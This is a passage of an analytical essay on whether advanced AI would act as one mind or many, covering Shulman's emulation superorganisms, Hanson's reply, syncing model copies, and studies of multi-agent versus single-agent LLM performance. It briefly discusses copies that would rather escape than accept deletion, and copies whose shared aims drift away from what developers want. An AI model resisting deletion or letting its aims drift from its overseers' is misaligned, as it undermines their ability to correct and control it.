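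Patel also suggested that mega-Sundar might write specific insights straight into its weights by "surgical modification". Some early evidence suggests that an AI can make useful edits of this kind. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his collaborators claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fixed a known bug in a small language model by changing its weights. The small model's score on a popular maths test rose sixfold. But the models Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and fixing a known bug is easier than adding what a specialist has learned in a month.

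### Shulman's superorganisms

Copies that want different things are not one mind, even if they share information. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) asked what would keep the copies' aims together. He considered brain emulations that can be copied as easily as other software, and defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations that are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

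Shulman thought that competition would favour such groups because they could freely delete their members. People work much better when they are rested and interested, so the owner of an emulation could save its state at its best moment, start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimated that this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A member of a superorganism would accept deletion, whereas a copy that cared mainly about itself would rather escape.

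Deletion would also make large experiments possible. A group could teach a million copies in different ways, keep the best student as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Shulman expected the gains in skill over many generations to matter even more than the gains from working at peak condition.

The selection would happen through the market. Owners would keep copying emulations until wages fell to the cost of running them. Suppose an hour of hardware costs $1 and an ordinary emulation earns $1 in that time. A superorganism that gets 20% more work out of the same hardware can pay $1.10 for it and still make a profit. Such bids push up the price of hardware until ordinary emulations no longer earn enough to cover it. In a market this competitive, even a modest advantage could eventually make superorganisms most of the population.

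Shulman didn't think the necessary attitude would be rare. Some people already believe that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, so they might regard replacement by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers risk death for a country. He also pointed out that an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would want those selves to care about each other. If it planned to split into two copies and cared about both equally, it would do best if neither copy would cheat the other.

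Shulman also had a remedy for copies whose values might drift as they had different experiences. Each would work for a short time and then be replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state. An organisation could test that state exhaustively and staff an army or a bureaucracy with billions of copies of it. He saw that this could help groups enforce treaties but could also make a totalitarian government permanent.

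However, the fresh copy lacks whatever its predecessor learned on the job. For longer tasks, Shulman proposed saving a new state after the copy had learned what it needed. But the copy's experiences up to that point might also have changed its values, so the organisation would have to repeat its tests on the new state.

### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. He read Shulman as assuming that a mind's values fit into a fairly small, fixed file, so that putting the same file everywhere would take no more resources than using different ones. Hanson doubted that values separate so easily from the rest of a large mind. When parts of a system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

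He also looked at evolution and human organisations. Values are more unified in one brain than in a family or a species, and more unified in a firm than in a nation. If sharing values were easy and very useful, one might expect to see more of it on large scales. This is reasonable evidence about creatures that have to reproduce or persuade each other, but weaker evidence about software, because software, unlike a nation's citizens, can start out as a million identical copies.

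Hanson also argues that, wherever their values come from, even creatures with perfectly matching values can coordinate badly, because many other things affect coordination. The crate-pushing robots are an example. People already get many of the benefits of coordination without shared values, by using property rights, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree before copying itself that each copy would start with certain resources and would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from unrelated emulations, and extending those rights to dealings between copies would take little extra effort.

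Hanson thought that using only brief copies of one central emulation would also reduce innovation. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge the adapted copies. Suppose a generalist scores 80 on both legal and engineering work, while a lawyer copy scores 95 on law and 40 on engineering, and an engineer copy scores the reverse. The generalist has the best average, but an organisation of only generalists would do both jobs worse than one that kept the specialists.

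He accepted that workers trained for the same tasks would often be copies of one emulation and would coordinate a little better as a result. He expected this to make organisations somewhat larger, but saw no reason why it would unite a whole civilisation.

If copies of a language model can average their updates as they learn, a group of them may keep some of the innovation that Hanson thought a group of emulations would lose. But a language model's values depend on the same weights as its knowledge, so his doubt about separating the two applies at least as much to language models as to brains.

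### Keeping copies in step

Copies can amount to one mind only if they synchronise quickly enough and their aims don't diverge. How quickly depends on the work. A bank's cash machines can act as one bank because each checks the same records before it pays out. If two machines lost contact with the records for an hour but kept paying out, a customer with £200 could withdraw it twice. An hour's delay would hardly matter for copies writing a history of the bank.

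The requirement becomes stricter as the copies get faster. If Bostrom's billion copies each thought ten thousand times as fast as a person, each would do more than a year's worth of thinking between hourly exchanges. They could exchange updates more often, but with the 2.5-second transfer calculated above, copies that stopped to share after every 2.5 seconds of work would spend half their time waiting. Compressing the updates, or continuing to work during the transfer, would reduce the wait.

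If a bad lesson enters the averaged weights, the aims of all the copies may drift together. The copies would still amount to one mind, though perhaps not one its developers wanted. Drift could also give the copies different aims, which would make them several minds. Identical weights don't rule this out, because the copies' contexts can be very different. One copy may have spent a month defending a department's budget while another spent it looking for cuts.

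Shulman's resets would restore the copies' original aims but erase what they had learned that month. Averaging the copies' weights would preserve some of that learning, but it could also spread a change in one copy's values to all the others. To keep only the new knowledge, the system would have to distinguish it from changes in values in each copy's weights.

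## The case that hard problems need minds that differ

Bostrom's copy clans and Patel's AI firm would work well mainly because their members are alike. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect progress to come from minds that differ and argue with each other. They think the familiar picture of a single AI improving itself until it surpasses everyone is almost certainly wrong.

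### Intelligence as a social product

Evans and colleagues start from history, claiming that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of group rather than a better brain. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language then let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy.

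They expect AI to continue this pattern. An agent with a hard problem would fork, give the copies different subtasks and recombine their results. A copy that met a subproblem it couldn't handle would start its own smaller group, which would dissolve when it finished. In the conjecture example, a copy working on algebraic methods might get stuck on a question about prime numbers, start three more copies to argue about it, and return to the algebra with their answer.

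The history is weaker evidence about AI than about people. Human groups were so useful partly because a single brain is limited, and a system without those limits might not need a group. Evans and colleagues also point out that language models learn from the accumulated output of human society. This could just as well support the one-mind view, since a single model has much of the knowledge that millions of people worked out together.

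They also argue on political grounds that AI systems with different values should check each other. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm. This may be a good reason for people to want several AI systems, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would need several minds to find a proof.

The idea that thinking involves many participants is older than language models. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described a mind as a large number of simple processes, which he called agents. When a child builds a tower of blocks, for instance, one agent finds a block, another grasps it and another puts it on top. None of these agents is intelligent alone, so they are closer to modules than to separate minds, and Minsky's theory is about how one mind works.

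The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments. People are good at defending what they already believe and even better at finding faults in what others say, so a group of people who disagree can catch mistakes that each would miss alone.

### Arguments inside one model

For evidence about AI, Evans and colleagues rely on an experiment that two of them helped conduct. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Two of the ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, were good comparisons because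 they were built from the same base models as the reasoning models.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in each chain of thought: questions that the text goes on to answer, shifts to a different approach, conflicts between views (such as "Wait, that can't be right"), and attempts to reconcile those views. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.86 across the four behaviours.

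Kim and colleagues compared models on the same problem and adjusted for the length of the text, since a longer chain of thought has more room for these behaviours. DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer its own questions more than once. The difference was 21.3 points for shifts of perspective and 19.1 for reconciliation. The differences between QwQ-32B and its counterpart ranged from 29 to 46 points across the four behaviours.

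The judge also divided each chain of thought into voices. In one chemistry problem it found five voices, including a sceptic that rechecked assumptions and a different voice that recalled similar reactions. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge found seven voices. One objected to the word "deep-seated" because the original sentence didn't contain that idea.

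To check this method, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates and had the judge work out who said what. The judge assigned 82% of the text correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check couldn't show whether the judge would mistake one person who keeps changing her mind for several speakers.

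Kim and colleagues also amplified the conversational style to test whether it helps a model get the right answer, which these counts don't show. They used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to be active for a recognisable kind of text. One of the 32,768 features is active on words like "Oh!", when a speaker is surprised or has just realised something. About two thirds of the passages that activated it were conversations.

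At every token, the experimenters added this feature's direction, d, to the model's internal activity, h:

h′ = h + s·d

The number s sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the feature.

The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The unchanged model solved 27.1% of 1,024 puzzles, compared with 54.8% with s at +10 and 23.8% with s at −10. At +10, all four conversational behaviours became more common and the model checked its intermediate results more often. A strength of 15 in either direction lowered accuracy.

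Doubling the accuracy is a large effect, but conversation may not have caused it. In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues amplified other features picked at random, and conversational features raised accuracy only about 4 points more than non-conversational ones. Most of the jump to 54.8% therefore seems to depend on something particular to the surprise feature. That could be a change of perspective, as they believe, or a greater readiness to notice a mistake and start again, which a person can do without imagining a colleague.

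Kim and colleagues then tested whether conversation would appear without encouragement. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, on Countdown by reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward for correct answers and 10% for correct formatting. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, while questions and conflicts became more frequent. By step 120, the judge found two distinct voices in the text, which used the word "we". But reconciliation hardly increased, and shifts of perspective became rarer after about step 160, when the model could reach answers with fewer of them.

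In a last experiment, models first learned from 500 solved puzzles, with the same puzzles and answers written either as dialogues between characters or as monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 38% of new puzzles if it had started with dialogues and 28% if it had started with monologues. For Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. Starting with dialogues also helped models spot false political headlines. This is good evidence that the form of the reasoning matters, at least for small models early in training. But a Qwen model that had seen neither version eventually caught up with the one that had started with dialogues.

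A chain of thought may also be a poor record of how a model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes Weiyan Shi, who co-wrote a study of these chains and warns that they may not be linked to the final output. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group has asked colleagues to stop treating them as traces of thinking. This doubt affects the counts of voices more than it does the other experiments, which changed something in the model or its training and then measured accuracy.

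### Several perspectives in one mind

Even if arguing voices make a model more accurate, they still belong to one running model, with one set of weights and one context, and each voice has access to every word the others have written. In the functional sense, this is one mind considering several views. Hobson's proposal to cut the cables leads to the same conclusion. If someone separated the sceptic in the chemistry problem from the rest of the text, only a few sentences of criticism would remain, with no sceptic to carry on working.

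So the experiment may show that a hard problem needs several perspectives without showing that it needs several minds. It supports using one long train of thought at least as well as it supports using a thousand copies of an AI, each with its own notes.

Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. They doubt that the distinction is clear, because according to some theories an individual's thinking develops from conversations with others. Evans and colleagues would probably add that reasoning models are at an early stage. They compare what these models produce today to the transcript of a single town hall meeting, whereas effective human groups also have specialists, hierarchies and several discussions at once. On this view, the voices inside one model would be enough for a puzzle, but harder problems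 would need separate agents.

If the distinction is unclear, the experiment can't be evidence for many minds over one. The prediction about harder problems may still be right, but Kim and colleagues didn't compare a model that argues with itself to a group of separate models. Testing the prediction would take experiments that divide the work and experiments in which copies of a model debate each other.

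### When a varied group beats the best

A well-known theorem seems to offer a more general argument. Hong and Page (2004) claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a randomly selected team can beat a team of the best performers. The intuition is that the best performers in a large pool are likely to be similar, so they get stuck in the same places.

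In the theorem, a problem is a finite list of possible solutions, each with a value. A solver is a fixed rule that turns any solution on the list into another one or leaves it alone. In its corrected form, the theorem assumes the following:

1. All solvers value the solutions in the same way, and no two solutions have the same value.
2. A solver never makes a solution worse, and applying the same solver twice in a row adds nothing.
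3. No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
4. Whenever a solution isn't the best one, at least one solver can improve it.
5. A single solver has the highest average result.
6. Members of a group take turns until none of them can improve the solution.
7. There are unlimited copies of every solver.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example with four solutions and three solvers. One can think of the solutions as four drafts of a proof:

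| Starting draft | Value | Solver 1 produces | Solver 2 produces | Solver 3 produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | B | A | B |
| B | 1/2 | B | C | B |
| C | 3/4 | D | C | C |
| D | 1 | D | D | D |
| Average value | 5/8 | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

Solver 1 is the best on average. But if it starts from draft A, it produces B and gets stuck, and so would a million copies of it. Solver 2 can turn B into C, which solver 1 can then turn into D. Together they reach D from any starting point.

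Even solvers 2 and 3 do better together than solver 1 does alone, by the average that the theorem uses. They get from A or B to C, so their average is (3/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 1)/4, or 13/16. This contradicts Romaniega's claim that no group can beat solver 1 in this example without including it.

Hong and Page add random selection and prove that, for some numbers N₁ and N, a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers does better than the best N₁ out of N random draws. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson uses a die to explain why this is less surprising than it sounds. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and solver 1 is the best. A random group chosen by 50 throws has a more than 99.9% chance of including all six solvers. The best 50 solvers from 10,000 throws will almost certainly be 50 copies of solver 1.

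The random group always succeeds because the assumptions guarantee that all six solvers together will find the best solution. The assumptions also guarantee that solver 1 sometimes fails and that its copies add nothing, so the 50 copies sometimes fail. Thompson concludes that the theorem has little content beyond its assumptions. She also showed that the theorem was false as first published, because Hong and Page hadn't required the solutions to have different values.

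Thompson was also unimpressed by Hong and Page's computer simulation, in which ten random solvers beat the ten best out of 6,840. She got the same result when she repeated it. But groups she chose to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She thought randomness rather than diversity had helped.

Kuehn (2017) defends the theorem in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*. He argues that Thompson's mathematical criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, and that she doesn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. He does think her point about randomness has considerable value. In later simulations, groups of the best performers beat diverse groups when similar solutions had similar values, but a larger pool of methods helped the diverse groups again.

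In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated Hong and Page's models and were more cautious. They concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but they don't think the models give reliable evidence of when. Ability may well matter more for an open conjecture. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* notes that earlier research tended to favour ability over diversity on difficult technical and mathematical problems.

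One of Thompson's objections has less force for AI than for people. She points out that an employer can't make thousands of clones of each job applicant, but an AI company can copy a model as often as it likes. The trouble is that Hong and Page assume, rather than prove, that extra copies of a mind add nothing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a second copy may find a way forward where the first got stuck. Copies can also divide up the work. Romaniega asks the reader to imagine creating either one Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, or a hundred of him to work on a hard problem. Under the theorem's assumptions, the other ninety-nine would be useless.

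The theorem also assumes that no one solver can do everything. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the advantage of diverse groups to the way their members' tools combine, but one solver could have several tools. In the example, a solver that had the rules of both solver 1 and solver 2, and switched between them whenever it got stuck, would reach D every time on its own. The third assumption rules this solver out. That's reasonable for people, but those who hold the one-mind view dispute whether it would be for a superintelligence.

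### Whether the parts of a mind are agents

Another defence of the plural view is that any powerful mind already consists of several agents. Kaj Sotala, who has written about multi-agent models of the mind, doubts that a realistic mind could ever stop being made of subagents. The part that works out how to build nanotechnology might share something with the part that reasons about other people, but he thinks they would be more efficient if each specialised.

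Sotala also expects a bottleneck. According to one hypothesis, people need time to think about an unfamiliar decision because memories stored in different parts of the brain have to take turns reaching the neurons that weigh the evidence. A computer chip also has limited memory and processing capacity. A large mind would therefore run many processes in parallel instead of forcing everything through one place. He accepts that training could remove outright contradictions between the parts.

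This raises the question of when a part counts as an agent. A biologist who uses AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is normally one agent with a tool. In *Hierarchical agency*, Jan Kulveit discusses systems in which it's useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. A corporation often fits this description because both it and its employees have plans and beliefs about its market. A random crowd usually doesn't, because one can predict it better from the behaviour of individuals than by treating it as an agent.

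A commenter who replied to Kulveit objected that a group of agents is a very poor model of a human mind, and said the idea is much more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter thought that describing a mind this way is possible but not very useful. The first AGIs would similarly have components with different abilities and tendencies, the commenter argued, but thinking of those components as agents wouldn't help much. Another critic argued that the brain can only do one piece of strategic thinking at a time, so a person is one agent who switches between goals.

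The objection seems right about modules and the voices in a chain of thought. It is weaker against sub-agents in a product like Claude Code, which are more like a corporation's employees. Sotala's point about efficiency is a good reason to expect the parts of a large mind to specialise and run in parallel, but those parts could still be modules.

### What one mind can't imitate cheaply

The plural view is true only if minds differ in ways that one mind couldn't simulate with as little compute. Some differences take very little compute to simulate. For example, if a sceptical algebraist would be useful, a reasoning model can write a few sentences from that perspective in its chain of thought.

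It's harder to imitate someone who knows less. A model that has just written a proof can try to read it as a stranger would, but its context still contains the reasoning that led to the proof. A fresh instance given only the finished proof has no such reasoning to ignore.

A colleague who has spent three weeks calculating special cases is harder still to imitate. The model can copy the colleague's tone in a sentence, but it can't produce the results without doing the calculations. It could do them itself and keep the notes, so even here a separate mind isn't strictly necessary. A second mind is worth having if running it and reading its report takes fewer resources than doing the same work in the first. That could be true when the answer is urgent and the work can be done in parallel, when three weeks of notes would crowd out everything else in the first mind's context, or when learning one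 skill makes a model worse at another, as with Hanson's specialised copies.

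## Does dividing a problem among sub-agents help at equal compute?

Five agents that each think for 1,000 tokens use 5,000 tokens in total. If they beat one agent that thought for 1,000, the extra thinking alone may explain why. An equal-compute comparison allows the single agent as much computation as the whole group. Many published comparisons don't do this, and others match only one kind of computation, such as the tokens a model writes but not the ones it reads.

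### One budget, whole or split

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. In plain words, a summary of the evidence can't reveal more about the answer than the evidence itself does. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context of a single agent, and M the messages that the members of a team write on the basis of C. Then

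I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount that one thing reveals about another. As in Ao and colleagues' theorem about a central decision maker, it follows that the single agent's lowest possible error rate is no higher than the team's, provided that it makes perfect use of its context.

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require a chain of facts, such as what year a film director's university opened. They took the questions from two sets, FRAMES and the harder MuSiQue, and used four models from three families: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. They capped each system's thinking tokens at limits ranging from 100 to 10,000. The single agent could use all of its tokens on one train of thought. In the main multi-agent design, a planner divided the question into steps, a worker handled each step with an equal share of the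 tokens, and a last agent combined the results.

With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across the models and question sets, while the step-by-step team averaged 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were 42.6% and 38.7%. Tran and Kiela also tried four other designs, including debate and a team with different roles. All four did worse than the single agent at 1,000 tokens, but at 10,000 tokens three were within a percentage point of it. Most of the teams clearly beat the single agent only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

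The exceptions included a test on MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens, where debating copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0%, compared with 41.9% for the single agent, or 45.5% when its instructions encouraged it to think for longer. Equal compute is hardest to guarantee in these comparisons because Gemini's count of its thinking tokens is only approximate.

The mistakes suggest why splitting the question didn't help. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the step-by-step team got wrong, while the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other named things, which sometimes produced an answer the single agent missed. More often the team strayed from the question, and in 23 cases its reasoning included the right answer but its final reply did not.

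Tran and Kiela then damaged the context to see what happens when an agent can't use it properly. They gave Qwen3-30B a budget of 1,000 tokens and replaced some of the tokens in its context with blanks or random words. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens, but the step-by-step team was ahead at 70%. This is consistent with the inequality, which compares the team's messages with the intact context, not with what an agent can extract from a damaged one.

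However, deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences didn't cause the reversal. Irrelevant sentences are probably closer than random words to what fills an agent's context during a long job. The experiment also covered only one model, so it shows that a reversal is possible but not how often one would occur in practice.

### One agent playing every part

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) points out that most multi-agent systems use the same model for every role. The planner, programmer and reviewer differ only in their instructions, tools and place in the procedure. A single agent could therefore play all the roles in turn within one conversation.

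They prove that it would produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities under three conditions. The tools must always return the same result for the same input, the choice of who acts next must depend only on the visible history, and the model must either pick its words without randomness or use the same random numbers in both cases. This is because the same model receives the same instructions and history at every step in both systems, so the next message has the same probabilities.

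This applies to teams whose members all see the full record. An ordinary sub-agent in Claude Code doesn't see it, so the single agent doesn't exactly reproduce that arrangement. The single agent has more information, which may help or hinder it.

A single conversation can also take less compute, because a language model can store its intermediate calculations for text it has already read. Suppose the record is 1,000 tokens long when the first of five roles begins, and grows by 1,000 tokens before each of the others. Five separate instances, each reading the whole record, process 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 + 5,000 = 15,000 tokens of input, while one agent that keeps its stored calculations processes only 5,000.

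Xu and colleagues took workflows that a program called AFlow had designed for GPT-4o mini and ran each of them with one agent. On six sets of problems in programming, mathematics and question answering, the single agent scored between 3.7 points lower and 1 point higher than the original workflow. On one set of questions the cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53, but the savings for GPT-4o mini are estimates that assume ideal storage. They also took measurements on a smaller open model, Qwen-3 8B. Using a single agent there was only slightly faster, though the score on programming problems rose from 86.8% to 90.5%.

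If every member of a team runs on the same model and can read the same record, none of them has private information, and one instance can do all their work. Calling them "planner" and "reviewer" therefore doesn't make them separate minds. One agent can't imitate a team of different models this way.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

A chain of facts is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks with different structures. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks in which an agent has to act, observe the result and act again.

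The largest gains were on tasks that an entry-level financial analyst would do. A single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time on average, and a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The single agent ran one search after another and didn't search widely enough, while team members could research different aspects of a merger at the same time.

The largest losses were in planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft. The single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the teams 17.0% to 34.6%, a relative loss of 39% to 70%. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory they could all already see, and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between them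 used part of the budget.

The 70% loss is the worst case among the teams, and came from a design whose agents work alone and whose results go into the final answer unchecked. The differences were mostly smaller on the other four sets of tasks. The teams' results ranged from a 35% loss to a 9% gain on web research, and all the teams did slightly worse than a single agent at fixing software.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. If so, teams will become less useful on any given task as models improve, though people will also give better models harder tasks. Their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in scores, but it identified the best design for 87% of the combinations they held back to test it.

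The single agent and the team had the same maximum number of rounds in total, but this didn't guarantee equal compute. By the researchers' measure, coordination added between 58% and 515% to the single agent's effort, depending on the design. The financial gains may therefore come partly from extra computation. Unequal compute is less likely to explain the Minecraft losses, since the teams did worse despite the extra effort.

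A study by Jwalapuram and colleagues, which Anchan and Sen describe, found both outcomes in comparisons where the costs were known. On general reasoning questions, six programs that automatically design teams of agents nearly always did worse than a much simpler method, in which one model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen. The simple method often cost less than a tenth as much.

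But on a task with several investors' transactions and long tables of prices, GPT-5 scored 57.0 with the simple method and 96.5 with a division of labour designed by an expert. For each investor, one agent extracted the relevant figures and another did the calculations, while ordinary code passed the work between them. The cost rose only 16%, from $478 to $555, so extra spending is unlikely to explain a gain of almost 40 points.

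The expert knew in advance that the investors could be handled separately. The automatic programs, which had to find a good division themselves, gained at most 6.6 points at two to five times the cost. The division also barely helped a weak model, raising GPT-4o's score from 22.1 to 22.6. A superintelligence might be good at finding such divisions, but only in problems that can be divided this way.

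### A million steps without an error

A single agent can fail at a long enough task even if every step is easy. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Earlier research had found that language models working alone began to fail after five or six discs.

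Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. The agent received the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the last move, and replied with the next move and the new position, which the system passed on to the next agent. For each move, several agents answered independently until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system also threw out replies that were too long or badly formatted, since these often came from an agent whose reasoning had gone wrong.

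If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of more than a million correct moves in a row without voting is less than 1 in 10^455. With voting, assuming that mistakes are independent and that only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

0.001³ / (0.001³ + 0.999³) ≈ 1 in a billion

Over 1,048,575 moves, the chance of any error is then about 0.1%. The actual system solved the puzzle without a mistake. Errors in individual votes weren't fully independent, though, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

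The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that dividing a problem helps at equal compute. The system made at least three calls to the model for every move, and it wasn't compared with a single agent given the same budget. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the system didn't have to work one out. Most importantly, the next agent needs to know only the position of the discs. Few real tasks have a current state that can be described so briefly and completely.

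A related theorem by Tang and colleagues, which Anchan and Sen discuss, implies that a team's relative advantage grows without limit as a task gets longer. Suppose one agent gets each step right with probability 0.9. If three agents try every step and a perfect judge picks a correct answer whenever there is one, the probability rises to 1 − 0.1³, or 0.999. Over 100 steps, the single agent succeeds about 0.003% of the time and the team about 90%.

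The theorem by Tang and colleagues gives the team three times as many calls as the single agent and assumes that the team members' mistakes are independent. It also assumes that the single agent never gets worse as its context fills up and that the team loses nothing in handoffs. Anchan and Sen conclude that the theorem is correct about the value of repeated attempts when the extra compute isn't counted. The theorem doesn't settle whether dividing a task helps.

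### Long contexts against lossy handoffs

Anchan and Sen think these results conflict mainly because each side leaves something out. Their model includes both the extra mistakes an agent makes as its context grows and the handoff loss. Division helps when the mistakes it avoids outweigh the handoff loss.

Their example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The task description takes up 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400. An agent that hands over to a fresh one writes it a 300-token summary. Log-loss, here minus the natural logarithm of the probability of success, measures unreliability. A log-loss of 0.01 corresponds to a failure rate of about 1%, and the losses of successive steps add up. Each step has a loss of 0.002 plus 0.000005 per token in the context, and each handoff adds 0.02.

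A single agent has 1,000 + 400t tokens in its context at step t, so its loss at that step is

0.002 + 0.000005 × (1,000 + 400t) = 0.007 + 0.002t

Over 100 transactions, this adds up to

100 × 0.007 + 0.002 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 0.7 + 10.1 = 10.8

The probability of getting through the whole ledger without a mistake is e^(−10.8), or about 0.002%.

Now suppose a fresh agent takes over after every transaction. The first agent has 1,400 tokens and a loss of 0.009. Each of the other 99 also has a summary, which makes 1,700 tokens and a loss of 0.0105, plus 0.02 for the handoff. The total is

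0.009 + 99 × 0.0305 = 3.0285

and the probability of success is about 5%.

If each agent handles five transactions, the first has losses of 0.009, 0.011, 0.013, 0.015 and 0.017, or 0.065 altogether. For each of the other 19, the summary adds 0.0015 at every step, or 0.0075 over five steps, and the handoff adds 0.02. That makes 0.0925 per agent, and the total is

0.065 + 19 × 0.0925 = 1.8225

which gives a probability of success of about 16%.

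The same sums for a ledger of only ten transactions give a different order:

| Who does the work | Loss over 10 transactions | Success | Loss over 100 transactions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.07 + 0.11 = 0.18 | 84% | 10.8 | 0.002% |
| A new agent for each transaction | 0.009 + 9 × 0.0305 = 0.2835 | 75% | 3.0285 | 5% |
| A new agent every five transactions | 0.065 + 0.0925 = 0.1575 | 85% | 1.8225 | 16% |

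A new agent for every transaction is worse than a single agent on the short ledger because nine handoffs cost more than the growing context does. The balance changes at 22 transactions. If λ is the loss per token of context, k the tokens that each step adds, s the length of the summary and h the loss per handoff, agents that each take one step win once the number of steps exceeds

2(h + λs) / (λk) = 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5

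For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/λk), which is √20, or 4.5, for this ledger, so five is close to the best choice. Five-step agents do better than the single agent from the eighth transaction on. At six or seven transactions they do very slightly worse, because the loss from the handoff still outweighs its benefit.

Anchan and Sen chose these numbers to be plausible and didn't measure them. The example also gives every step the same thinking budget but doesn't count the compute used to write the summaries.

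The model explains much of the disagreement. If long contexts do no harm, λ is zero, handoffs only add loss, and a single agent is always at least as good. Tran and Kiela's theorem covers this case. In the Towers of Hanoi, the agents pass on the complete position, so h is close to zero. It must be, because at 0.02 per handoff, a million handoffs would add a loss of about 20,000, which no amount of voting could offset. Even on the ledger, if handoffs lost nothing, using a new agent for every transaction would be the best of the three arrangements, succeeding 35% of the time.

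### The ledger with a real model

Anchan and Sen then tested the model on actual ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open language model from OpenAI. Each ledger began with a balance of 50,000. Some entries cancelled an earlier transaction or released money set aside earlier, but gave only a reference number for it. So an agent had to find the amount in its context, up to twelve transactions back, or in the note from its predecessor.

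The single agent's failure rate rose from 2.7% per step, with fewer than 2,000 tokens in its context, to 71% with more than 36,000. To measure the handoff loss, they had agents process twelve transactions and then do the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. Allowing for the difference in context length, a handoff cost about 0.036. From these measurements they predicted that five-step agents would start to win at ten transactions, and they calculated how often each system should succeed on longer ledgers:

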